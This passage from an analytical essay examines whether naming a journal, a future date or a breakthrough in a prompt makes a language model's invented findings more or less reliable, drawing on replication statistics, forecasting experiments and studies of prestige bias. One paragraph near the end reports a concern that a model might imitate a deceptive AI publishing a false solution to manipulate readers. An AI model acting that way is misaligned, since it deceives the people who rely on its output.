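|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% true; 80% power, 5% threshold | 80 | 45 | 64% | 39% |
| 2% true; 80% power, 5% threshold | 16 | 49 | 25% | 10% |
| 2% true; 95% power, 0.5% threshold | 19 | 5 | 80% | 16% |

So prestige can lower or raise reliability, depending on whether the stricter evidence makes up for the less likely hypotheses. In this example, nearly all of the improvement comes from the stricter threshold, since raising the power alone would lift the PPV only from 25 to 28 per cent. To meet both the threshold and the power requirement for an effect of the same size, a study would need about two and a half times as many participants.

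The last column adds Ioannidis's bias term, $u$, which is the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive because of flexible analysis, selective reporting or poor design. At $u = 0.10$, the strict journal loses almost all of its advantage. Its threshold admits only five false findings by chance, but bias adds another 98. A demanding significance threshold therefore does little for surprising claims unless the journal also restricts how researchers arrive at the result, for example by requiring them to register their analysis in advance.

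### How far the pessimistic assumptions hold

Ioannidis concluded that most published findings are false in most fields. He estimated that a finding's chance of being true ranged from 85 per cent, for a large, well-conducted trial of a hypothesis with even odds of being true, to 0.1 per cent, for exploratory searches through thousands of possible relationships. These estimates depend on uncertain inputs, many of which he chose as plausible values for each type of research, though the arithmetic is sound.

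In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) accept that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but call the proof partly circular. The only types of study that Ioannidis rates as more likely true than false are those he gave at least a 50 per cent chance to begin with. They trace this to two of his choices. First, he treats all significant results alike, so a result far beyond the threshold supports a claim no more than one that barely passes. Second, his bias term removes most of a study's value as evidence, even at the "minimal" level of 10 per cent, as the table above shows.

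Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply*, answered that the formula works with any significance threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and the conventional limit of 0.05. He also maintained that most research findings outside large trials would have less than a 50 per cent chance of being true even without bias. This reply answers the charge about thresholds fairly well, because anyone with a stronger result can put a smaller $\alpha$ into the formula, but it does not settle how large the bias $u$ is.

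Ioannidis also argued that findings are less likely to be true in "hot" fields, where many teams chase the same question. Goodman and Greenland replied that more studies produce more false positives but not a higher proportion of them. Each side is right about a different quantity. Suppose ten teams independently test each of Colquhoun's 1,000 hypotheses. A positive result picked at random from all their work is still true 64 per cent of the time. But at least one team will report a positive result for practically all of the 100 true hypotheses and for 361 of the 900 false ones, so a hypothesis with at least one positive result is true only 22 per cent of the time. The 22 per cent figure applies when a journal publishes one team's positive result and receives nothing from the other nine.

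A second positive result makes a claim far more reliable when the number of attempts is public. In *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) agree with Ioannidis's diagnosis but show that replication raises the PPV. In the simplest case, each independent positive result multiplies the odds by 16, so a second would raise the surprising hypotheses' probability of being true from 25 per cent to 84 per cent. Leading journals print very few replications, so their papers mostly present a claim after its first positive result.

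The share of positive results that are false depends heavily on the share of tested hypotheses that are true, which nobody knows. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values’* objects that Colquhoun's figure of 10 per cent for true hypotheses is only an assumption. If 55 per cent were true, false positives would make up just 5 per cent of positive results. *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true* (Jager and Leek, 2013) used p-values from the abstracts of 77,430 papers in five leading medical and epidemiology journals to estimate that 14 per cent of the reported positives were false. With 80 per cent power and no bias, this would mean that about 28 per cent of the tested hypotheses were true.

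Critics found several weaknesses in that study, but Schimmack and Bartoš (2023) used a different method in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* and reached a similar estimate of 13 per cent for trials in top medical journals. But they also found clear evidence that publication bias had inflated effect sizes. These journals are the most likely to demand large trials, so we can't assume the estimates hold for social psychology or gene hunting. Still, the estimates are strong evidence against the claim that most findings in leading medical journals are false.

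A more basic complaint is that real effects vary continuously in size, and many are tiny, so they do not divide into true and false. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated literatures with such effects and counted a hypothesis as true if the effect exceeded half a standard deviation. Where effects clustered around zero, the PPV of a well-run trial fell from 85 to 76 per cent, and that of a large exploratory study in epidemiology from 20 to 17 per cent. The pessimistic results therefore do not depend on the division into true and false, although they still depend on low odds and appreciable bias, which Neves and colleagues took from Ioannidis for this comparison.

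### The winner's curse

Even when a claim is true, the number reported with it can be badly exaggerated. One cause is the winner's curse, a term that comes from auctions. When oil companies bid for drilling rights, each estimates how much oil a site holds. The company with the highest estimate tends to win and to overpay, even when the average estimate is about right. Young and colleagues apply the idea to journals, where the most spectacular results are the winning bids. Unlike a winning bidder, though, a journal suffers little from the exaggeration, and most of the harm falls on its readers.

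Van Zwet and Cator prove that, when errors are normally distributed, estimates that pass a cut-off overstate the size of the true effect on average. They also prove that the overstatement grows as the cut-off rises and shrinks relative to the effect as power increases.

If the true effect is 0.20 and each study has a standard error of 0.10, an estimate must exceed 0.196 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. About half the studies meet this threshold, and their estimates average about 0.28, or 1.4 times the true effect. If a venue accepts only estimates of at least 0.40, about one study in 44 qualifies, and the average among these is about 0.44, more than twice the true effect. Readers can't detect this exaggeration from the usual 95 per cent confidence interval, which extends 0.196 on each side of the estimate and so lies entirely above the true effect for every study that reaches 0.40.

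Larger studies remove most of the problem under the first rule but would almost never be published under the second. With four times as many participants, the standard error halves to 0.05. About 98 per cent of studies are then significant, and their average estimate is 0.20, the correct value. But only about one in 30,000 would report 0.40 or more. A venue that accepts only big effects will therefore publish mostly small studies, which fits what Munafò and colleagues found in psychiatric genetics.

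A stricter significance threshold can make the claim that an effect exists more credible but the reported size less accurate. A threshold of 0.5 per cent keeps out more false hypotheses, but if the studies stay the same size, it also raises the cut-off that estimates of true effects must pass. In the example, the cut-off rises to 0.28 and the average published estimate to 0.34. Van Zwet and Cator warn about this side-effect of tightening the threshold.

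A reader who expects the inflation can allow for it. Experienced bidders lower their bids to avoid overpaying, but Young and colleagues do not know whether senior scientists discount high-profile papers in the same way. They also acknowledge that economists disagree about how much the winner's curse affects real markets. Their essay argues by analogy, with few direct observations of publishing. The mathematics gives firmer support, since it shows that some inflation must follow whenever selection favours large estimates, but the amount in a given journal has to be measured.

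### Newsworthiness and trustworthiness

Selection sometimes makes interest and reliability appear to trade off when they don't. In *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, McElreath explains why the most newsworthy studies seem to be the least trustworthy. Reviewers can produce this pattern just by caring about both qualities, even if there are no bad researchers or careless editors.

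His simulation gives 200 research proposals unrelated random scores for newsworthiness and trustworthiness. Reviewers add the scores and accept the top 10 per cent. Among the 20 accepted proposals, the scores have a correlation of −0.77. Because acceptance depends on the total, a proposal with modest news value must be exceptionally trustworthy to get in, while a sensational one can be much less so. A script he posted online as rmcelreath (2017) starts with papers in which rigour and innovation are positively correlated, at 0.25. Selecting the top tenth can still make the correlation negative among the chosen papers.

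Accepted proposals are still better on average than the rest. With the scores in standard deviations, they average about 1.24 above the mean of all proposals on both newsworthiness and trustworthiness. Even the sensational ones are more trustworthy than the average proposal. A proposal with a newsworthiness of 2.5 needs a trustworthiness above about −0.7 to be accepted, and the accepted ones average 0.4. Accepted proposals of ordinary newsworthiness average 2.2, which makes the sensational ones look poor by comparison. As McElreath notes, some proposals with below-average trustworthiness are accepted because they are newsworthy, but in this simulation acceptance always raises a proposal's expected trustworthiness.

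Selected work becomes worse than average only under a further condition. Suppose the journal gives weight $w_N$ to newsworthiness and $w_T$ to trustworthiness, and the two have a correlation of $\rho$ among all submissions. With normally distributed scores, the average trustworthiness of the accepted papers falls below that of the submissions when

$$w_T + \rho\, w_N < 0$$

If a journal weights news value and evidence equally, selection can't make a claim less reliable, because that would require a correlation between the two below −1. If it gives news value three times the weight, a correlation below −1/3 is enough. Such a correlation is conceivable, since surprising hypotheses are less likely to be true. The danger therefore arises when a journal gives surprise much more weight than evidence in a field where surprising claims are usually wrong.

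The simulation suggests that naming a journal in a prompt has a different effect from asking for something sensational. Naming the journal moves the predictor from all papers to the accepted ones, which may be an improvement. Adding that the paper caused a worldwide stir then narrows the selection to the most newsworthy accepted papers, which are less trustworthy on average.

### When the worry applies to a predictor

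The percentages above describe experiments that somebody ran, and an invented experiment supports its claim less well. Suppose a venue prints only positive results, and a user picks one of Colquhoun's 1,000 hypotheses at random and asks for the paper on it. The predictor will write a positive result whichever hypothesis the user picked, so the claim will be true 10 per cent of the time. This holds even if the predictor has perfect information about which hypotheses are true, because the request allows only a positive result. If the user lets the predictor choose the hypothesis, a predictor with that information will choose true ones more often, because they lead to positive papers more often, and 64 per cent of its claims will be true. For a predictor with no such information, the figure stays at 10 per cent.

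Whether a particular venue cue adds to this depends on three conditions. First, the model must have learned which results the venue selects. It can learn this without seeing rejected studies, from which results appear under which journal headers. But Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant parts of the world, because distant details do less to improve its predictions. Few words in a paper depend on how large an effect the editors prefer, so a model might learn that *Nature* abstracts sound important without learning how much their effects shrink in replications. If it has learned no difference between journals, naming one doesn't change the output, which still reflects whatever selection all published research has in common.

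The cue must also be credible to the model. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious work or an April Fools' joke. They suggest adding further observations, such as detailed reviews and reliable news reports, until a joke becomes unlikely. A journal header's effect shrinks in proportion to the probability the model assigns to its being false. If estimates average 0.44 in the journal and 0.28 in ordinary papers, a model that gives the header a 50 per cent chance of being genuine will produce estimates that average 0.36.

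Finally, the cue makes a claim less reliable only if it changes the result and not just the style. A model asked for a *Nature* paper could write a grander opening sentence and a shorter methods section but report the same effect it would have reported for a specialist journal. The claims might then sound more important without the number being less accurate. If a user supplies real data and asks only for a write-up, $y$ is already fixed, so selection can affect the wording and emphasis but not the finding.

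## What does a predictor infer from a future date or an announced breakthrough?

A model's training data contain thousands of genuine articles with *Nature* at the top, so the model can learn from examples what kind of text follows the journal's name. The data contain no genuine articles from 2040. The documents that carry that date are novels, forecasts, spoofs, planning papers and misprints, all written before data collection ended, so the model can't determine from the date alone which kind of document it is predicting.

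### Forecasts and counterfactual presents

A paper dated 2040 could be real, if data collection continued for longer than it seems to have, or someone could have written it today. Hubinger and colleagues call the second case a *counterfactual present*, an imagined version of today in which the prompted text exists. A predictor that assumes the first case would allow for the progress that medicine or physics is likely to make by 2040, while one that assumes the second would produce whatever a writer today would put in a paper with that date.

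Suppose a model estimates that ten documents in every million carry a 2040 date but were not written then. It also assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to the collection having continued into the 2040s, in which case another 100 per million would be genuine 2040 papers. The expected number of genuine papers is therefore 0.1 per million, so a document with a 2040 header has about a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. If the model instead assigned a 50 per cent chance to the collection having continued, that figure would be 83 per cent. The inference therefore depends heavily on what the model has learned about when its data end.

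Hubinger and colleagues saw arguments for and against a model predicting text from the real future. Training text comes from many different years, and developers often train a finished model further on newer documents, so a model should not rule out text from after its original cutoff. But it might learn that no text comes after a fixed date. Their best guess in early 2023 was that the models of the day mostly produced counterfactual presents, meaning text from an altered version of the present.

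The evidence on how models treat future dates was slight. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when told to write from a later date. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of it whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its answers were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted reports of midterm election victories in years without midterms and of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues called this evidence preliminary and indirect, and the same doubts led them to withdraw their future-date example. These observations of 2022 models are a poor guide to how a 2026 model treats a date.

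If a model does stay in the present, a user can get from it only what somebody might plausibly write now. Asking for more creates a second problem, because the model then has to account for a very improbable document. It might infer that the field has advanced, which would be harmless. It might also infer that the text is fiction, or a prompt written to extract an answer. In the last case, a good prediction could be a longer prompt instead of an answer.

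Hubinger and colleagues suggested two ways to train models that do forecast. Developers could present the training text in date order, so that the model always predicts documents written after those it has seen. But the gaps between documents would mostly be short, so a model that learned to predict the next day might not be able to predict the next decade. Alternatively, developers could use the date and source labels described earlier, as long as they never trained on a false one.

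Researchers have built smaller versions of both ideas. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) pointed out that many facts expire while most models learn from a snapshot of text, and they made a dataset to test knowledge of facts that change. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) observe that most large models still learn from text without explicit dates. Their model, TLM-1, is designed to capture how language changes over time, but it is an encoder, which analyses text and is not normally used to write papers.

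### Next year's abstracts

*Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) comes closest to the original request. Li and Flanigan trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 37,816 abstracts of language-processing papers from 2003 to 2019. They used the 2020 abstracts to tune the models and the 2021 abstracts to test them.

A second network tracked how each word's use had changed from year to year and predicted whether it would become more or less common. "Pretrain", for example, became much more frequent after 2018. The system used these predictions to raise or lower each word's score whenever GPT-2 chose the next word. In the best version, the size of the adjustment also depended on the sentence so far, because a simpler version had put fashionable terms where they made no sense.

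This version predicted the 2021 abstracts better than ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same papers. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between at each step, was 19.8. The ordinary model's was 22.8 when trained on all the earlier years, and the best model trained only on recent years reached 21.1. In a human evaluation, this version scored 50 per cent for proposing new methods and the ordinary model 25 per cent, but both scored only 17 per cent for new problems.

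A model can forecast to some extent what next year's papers will look like. The best version's sample abstract describes an unsupervised method for finding names in text and claims that it beat existing methods "by a large margin" in experiments, though nobody ran any. The ordinary model's sample makes a similar claim for three languages, which suggests that such claims come from the form of an abstract and have little to do with forecasting.

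### Models with a past cutoff

Nobody can yet check a paper from 2040, but if a model is trained only on text written through 1930, we can ask it about 1936 and compare its answers with what happened.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that prompting a modern model to behave as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date does not reliably remove its knowledge of what came after, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

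One of the largest is talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including scientific journals and patents. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measures the improbability the model assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Improbability was higher for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise for TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff, and for other historical models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A modern model helped to choose those events, so the set favours events covered by such models' training data.

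These measurements show that later events are harder to predict, as one would expect. They don't show whether the model responds to a later date with a forecast or with fiction. Its descriptions of the future are more suggestive, but they don't settle the question. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, and a second world war as unlikely. This looks much like a counterfactual present, since a writer in 1930 might have produced it when asked about 2026. However, an honest forecast from 1930 could have contained the same mistakes.

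Levine and colleagues propose a sharper test, checking whether a model can arrive at inventions that came after its cutoff. Their candidates include Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also quote Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They gave no results for such inventions when they introduced talkie, but they did test whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write short computer programs after seeing a few examples. The only correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, such as changing addition to subtraction to reverse a code.

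Success on an invention test would also need careful checking, because later knowledge gets into collections of old text through wrong dates and modern editors' introductions. Despite filtering, talkie can give some details of the Second World War and its immediate aftermath, such as the division of Germany. If it described a helicopter well, someone would have to rule out that its training data described one.

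### Stories set in the future

Another group of tests uses a model's real training cutoff. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked ChatGPT in mid-2023 about events of 2022. At the time, OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of the model's training data. A direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked which was most likely to win. A story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two assistants together ran each prompt 100 times.

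| 2022 award | Actual winner | ChatGPT-4 correct, direct prompt | ChatGPT-4 correct, story prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

The improvement is large, but much of it comes from getting the model to answer at all. For best actor, ChatGPT-4 made no prediction in almost half of the direct trials and named several people in another 26 per cent. When it named one person, it chose Smith 19 times and Denzel Washington 7 times, so it was right in 73 per cent of those trials. For best actress, it was right in about 22 per cent of the trials where it made a pick, still well below the 42 per cent in the stories.

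Asking for a story can produce a definite answer that is wrong, as the older ChatGPT-3.5 shows. In its stories, J. K. Simmons won the supporting actor award 83 per cent of the time and Olivia Colman won the actress award 69 per cent of the time, but neither won in reality. The test also covered only five awards, and asking the same question 100 times does not produce 100 independent forecasts.

Later information might also have reached the model. Pham and Cunningham tested this by asking for winning lottery numbers, college basketball results and the top films of early 2022, and both models failed with both types of prompt. These failures are evidence against a general leak, but a few reports about the Academy Awards could still have reached the model. The perfect score for Kotsur is hard to explain by prediction alone, since the awards season had not begun by September 2021.

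ChatGPT refused direct requests to forecast inflation and unemployment, but it gave figures in a fictional speech by Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, set in October 2022. On average, Powell's monthly inflation figures were closer to what American consumers had told a University of Michigan survey they expected than to the inflation that occurred. The figures were less accurate when the speaker was an unnamed economics professor. Telling the model about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which should have helped, made Powell's figures lower and less accurate.

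A scene set in 2022 thus produced something close to people's expectations, which is what a counterfactual present would contain. But a good forecaster in September 2021 would probably also have underestimated the coming inflation. The direct prompts also mentioned 2022, so the experiment compares stories with questions and does not isolate the effect of the date.

### Explanations for an announced breakthrough

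A prompt can announce a great result without giving a date. The prediction then depends on how likely each explanation for the announcement is. The result may be real. The researchers may have been lucky with noisy data, made a mistake or committed fraud. The text may be a novel or a parody, or an AI system may have written it.

How common each explanation is depends on the field. Luck matters in experiments with small samples, but in mathematics the explanation is nearly always error. A good example is the problem of whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A correct answer carries a prize of one million dollars. Gerhard Woeginger's *The P-versus-NP page* lists 116 attempts and related papers, ending in September 2016. Many are purported proofs that P equals NP and many others are purported proofs that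 it doesn't, so every proof in at least one of these groups is wrong. One contributor claimed in June 2015 to have proved that they are equal, and in February 2016 to have proved that they are different.

According to Woeginger, experts have thoroughly verified and accepted only one of the journal papers on the list, and it does not settle whether P equals NP. It shows that the approach behind the first attempt on the list can never work. Some other entries were published by Springer or in peer-reviewed journals, and one received a certificate of merit from a conference. One author changed "algorithm" to "heuristic" in his title within ten days, and another added a note saying that his method does not work. At least one entry is plainly a joke. It argues that P does not equal NP because, if it did, a competent computer scientist could quickly have found the proof, and nobody has.

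A model that knows this history should expect a paper titled "P=NP" to contain a flawed proof, but that isn't a reason to ignore every new claim. *In Praise of PNP Proofs* (2014), by the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan, argues against dismissing all such attempts as a waste of time. Lipton and Regan say they have spent a good deal of time on them.

### How far cues can raise the odds

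A traditional rule of thumb is that after $n$ attempts with no successes, the next attempt has a $1/(n+2)$ chance of succeeding. For Woeginger's 116 entries this gives 1 in 118, although some of the entries are not separate attempts. If we round this to 1 in 100 for announcements of this kind, the odds that one is valid are 1:99.

A cue multiplies these odds by how many times more likely it is to appear with a valid announcement than with an invalid one. If a cue is 50 times more likely to appear with a valid one, the odds rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a 34 per cent chance that the announcement is valid. A second, independent cue that is 20 times more likely with a valid announcement raises the odds to 1,000:99, or a 91 per cent chance.

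A count of 10,000 announcements, 100 of them valid, gives the same result. Suppose the first cue, such as acceptance by a strict journal, accompanies half of the valid announcements and 1 per cent of the invalid ones. Then 50 valid and 99 invalid announcements have it. Suppose the second cue, such as favourable news coverage, accompanies 60 per cent of valid announcements and 3 per cent of invalid ones. If it is independent of the first, 30 valid and about 3 invalid announcements have both cues.

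News coverage isn't independent of acceptance, because reporters write about what leading journals publish. Suppose 30 per cent of the invalid papers that got past the journal also receive favourable coverage. About 30 invalid papers then remain alongside the 30 valid ones, and the chance of validity is 50 per cent instead of 91. Among accepted papers, the coverage has a strength of only 2. A prize, an admiring editorial and a press release may all rest on the same referees' reports, so a prompt that combines them adds much less evidence than the product of their separate strengths.

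Some cues in a prompt make an announced breakthrough less likely to be valid. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo discusses prompts that praise a character to get better answers, including the extreme case of a woman with an IQ of 9000 and a computer of unlimited power. Praise helps only if characters described that way tend to give correct answers in the model's training text. A sober description of an expert may meet this condition, but an IQ of 9000 appears only in fiction, where supposed geniuses often make foolish mistakes. If such praise were ten times as common with invalid announcements as with valid ones, it would cut a 1 in 100 chance that an announcement is valid to about 1 in 1,000.

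Nardo argues that stating that the story is true does not help, because that sentence is part of the same text and the model can treat it as fiction too. The same applies to a header crediting the paper below it with ending all disease and winning its author three Nobel Prizes. Nardo's argument is theoretical and has no measurements behind it. It applies best to base models, since an assistant may interpret the praise as an instruction to try hard.

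As AI systems improve, an AI becomes a more likely author of impressive work. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 was probably played by two brilliant humans but by 2022 almost certainly involved a machine. A future date also makes an AI author more likely. In one of their tests, a version of GPT-3.5 ended an essay called "The future of AI" by stating that an AI had written it, although its training as an assistant may have encouraged that ending. They worry most that a model asked for an improbably good result might imitate a deceptive AI that published a false solution to manipulate its readers. More immediately, a request for a better research paper may lead the model to imitate an AI instead of a better human researcher.

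### A genuine paper without its contents

The 91 per cent in the worked example applies to documents that other people wrote. A perfect predictor continuing the same opening would also produce valid text 91 per cent of the time, because its probabilities would reflect what valid proofs contain. But a real model can assign the same probability to the opening belonging to a valid proof without being able to write the proof.

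RSA-2048 illustrates the difference between inferring that an answer exists and knowing the answer. It is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has made public. Anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair of factors instantly by multiplying them, but finding the pair is extremely hard. Suppose a prompt convinces a model that a team has succeeded and that the next line gives the factors. The model may correctly infer that the line holds two odd numbers of about 309 digits each. It will still get the digits wrong because, as with any result it cannot derive, it can only write something that resembles the answer.

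The same applies to a proof, where the failure is harder to see. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson advises readers to ignore an author's credentials and look for warning signs in the manuscript. The first is that the author cannot explain why the argument fails for similar problems that are known to be easy. He is fairly sure that every attempt he has seen fails this test. A real explanation would be a strong cue, but a user can't put one in a prompt without already having the proof. Writing "Section 6 explains why the argument does not apply to the easy cases" would only lead the model to write a section that sounds like such an explanation.

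Mistakes can also undo the cue's effect, because the model bases each prediction on the text it has already written. After a faulty step, the document looks more like the many failed proofs in the model's training data, so an accurate predictor should continue it as a failed proof.

Conditioning can still help when a model is able to produce the result but would not do so by default. For instance, a more convincing header might lead to a serious attempt instead of the general discussion that a bare title might produce. The header brings out an ability the model already has, but the wording of the date or announcement does not determine whether the model has that ability.

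### Asking for success in a game of chance

Asking a text predictor for the kind of paper that became famous closely resembles a family of methods in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn rewards. In these methods, the program is trained on records of past behaviour to predict which action came next, given the situation and the total reward, or *return*, that eventually followed. Someone then specifies a high return, and the program takes the actions that tended to precede one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this *return-conditioned supervised learning* in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022).

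*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster et al., 2022) shows how the method fails when outcomes depend on chance. In its gambling example, one action always earns a reward of 1 and two others earn random rewards. The safe action is best, but the method doesn't learn this even with unlimited data.

Suppose a safe action earns 1, while a gamble pays 5 one time in ten and otherwise loses 1. Every record with a return of 5 comes from a gamble, so a program asked for a return of 5 gambles every time. It has correctly learned which action preceded that return, but the outcome depends on chance, so it loses 0.4 on average instead of earning 1. Paster and colleagues conclude that such methods can reliably achieve only goals that do not depend on the environment's randomness.

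Asking for a research paper with a particular effect size is therefore a mistake, because effect size depends partly on luck. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, where the true effect was 0.20, a small study was about 700 times more likely than one four times its size to report an effect of at least 0.40. A predictor asked for the methods section of a paper with that result should therefore describe a small study. Someone who carried out that study would find an effect of 0.20 on average, and usually one below 0.40. But researchers choose the sample size, so asking for a large one does not select for luck.

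*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a program's actual return closely followed the requested return up to about the highest in its data. When the request went beyond that, performance dropped sharply instead of levelling off. The size of the drop depended on the quality of the data and the design of the network. These programs were not writing papers, so this is only an analogy, but a request for a breakthrough from 2040 also asks for something better than any example in the training data.

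## Does naming a journal change what a language model writes or believes?

A journal's name can bias an invented finding only if the model has learned what the journal selects and the name changes the model's output. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately, mostly by having models judge text rather than write it.

### Which ideas reach which journals

The best evidence that language models can learn what journals select comes from Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They took articles published after June 2025 in eight social sciences and reduced each to a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing. Experts had sorted the journals into four tiers of prestige, and a model had to classify each pitch by its journal's tier. The test had 200 pitches per field (120 in management),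 spread evenly over the tiers, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

Gong and colleagues trained three inexpensive language models for each field on about 2,100 to 5,600 other pitches labelled with their tiers. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. Two leading general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, averaged about 32 per cent when prompted without this training. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, whose most common answer was right for 41.6 per cent of the pitches on which they did not tie. The best trained model was right for 59.2 per cent of all the management pitches.

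The publication record therefore contains a pattern that a model can easily learn, but prompted models barely used it, partly because they rated leniently. Of 11 leading models tested on the management pitches in March 2026, six never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the pitches in a single tier.

Prompted models did much better at comparing two management pitches. Three leading models picked the one from the higher tier 74 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 76 per cent before the special training and 84 per cent after it. So ordinary models can often identify which of two ideas a better journal would take, even though they can't predict how good the journal would be.

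Prompted models may also do better with complete papers than with pitches. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that a model's verdict on finance papers predicted which would appear in the top three finance journals. The useful information came from its judgments of correctness and exposition, which are hard to make from a pitch.

What the trained models learned is less clear. Gong and colleagues argue that it was more than superficial wording, because untrained models would have exploited that too. But the untrained models had no examples showing which wording goes with which tier. Shortening the management pitches to bare statements of the idea reduced the trained GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 55 to 49 per cent. The accuracy of the smaller trained model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5 to 33 per cent, so it evidently relied heavily on the framing.

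The standard also changes over time. One model scored 58 per cent after training on recent management papers but 47 per cent after training on papers from 2015 to 2020. In the second case, it put about 50 per cent too many pitches in the top tier. A journal's name in a prompt may therefore mean something different depending on the year given with it.

### Recognising a top-journal paper and writing one

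The pitches contained no results, so this experiment tests whether models can learn which questions a journal selects. A model could recognise a question that suits a leading psychology journal without having learned that the effects reported there shrink when someone repeats the studies.

The models also worked in the opposite direction from a predictor with a journal header. They estimated $P(v \mid q)$, the chance that a question $q$ came from venue $v$, whereas the predictor needs $P(q \mid v)$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

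$$P(q \mid v) = \frac{P(v \mid q)\,P(q)}{P(v)}$$

A perfect predictor's probabilities would obey this rule, but a trained classifier only outputs one of four labels, and its training never required it to write a pitch. Suppose one in 1,000 of the pitches a model normally writes would suit a top journal. The model might recognise such a pitch every time and still be no more likely to write one when asked.

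In a side experiment closer to a venue cue, Gong and colleagues described the tiers to the prompted models by naming well-known lists of journals. The models often listed individual journals in their reasoning, then matched the pitch to a group of journals by style and topic. They still fell well short of the trained models' accuracy, but their reasoning suggests that they associate a journal's name with a style and a set of topics. If asked to write for a named journal, such a model would probably get the topic and style right before anything else.

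The style a model adopts for a named journal could include claims of novelty. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) compared articles within each of 15 journals and found that GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, tended to give higher quality scores to those containing certain words. "Novel" and "first" were associated with higher scores in five journals, and "we" in 11. The words may not have caused the higher scores, since better articles may use them more often. But if a model associates these words with quality, a request for an excellent paper could well produce more of them.

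### Believing a claim and rating a researcher

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether where a paper was published affects how models respond to it. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) found that a journal's prestige had almost no effect on whether models judged claims correctly. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts that attach citations to claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The prompts are divided equally among the four combinations of true or false claims with real or invented citations. Khurana and colleagues drew the venues for the invented citations from a pool of 480, divided into four tiers of prestige. They tested three models on the full set and four more on a sample of 15,000 prompts, and used another language model to mark the answers.

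Within each model, the error rates for the four tiers differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige. Attaching an invented citation to a true claim mattered much more, raising the error rate by 3 to 22 points, depending on the model.

Simple deference can't explain that increase, because a model that deferred to the citation would have accepted more true claims and made fewer errors on them. In three of the models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini), invented citations also reduced errors on false claims, so citations seem to have made these models more likely to reject claims in general. In three others, invented citations increased errors on false claims.

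The finding on prestige has a possible weakness, because the comparison between tiers appears to combine true and false claims. If a famous journal's name made a model accept 5 percentage points more of both, the model would make more errors on the false claims and correspondingly fewer on the true ones, so its overall error rate would stay the same. A comparison limited to false claims would reveal such an effect.

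In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) found that the journal had a large effect in a different task. They asked four models to rate candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, ranging from graduate scholarships to business loans. The candidates had the same qualifications but came from either the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. They had published in either *Nature* or *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a little-known open-access journal.

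| | Published in *Nature* | Published in the little-known journal |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate from MIT | 7.97 | 6.23 |
| Candidate from Guayaquil | 7.82 | 5.69 |

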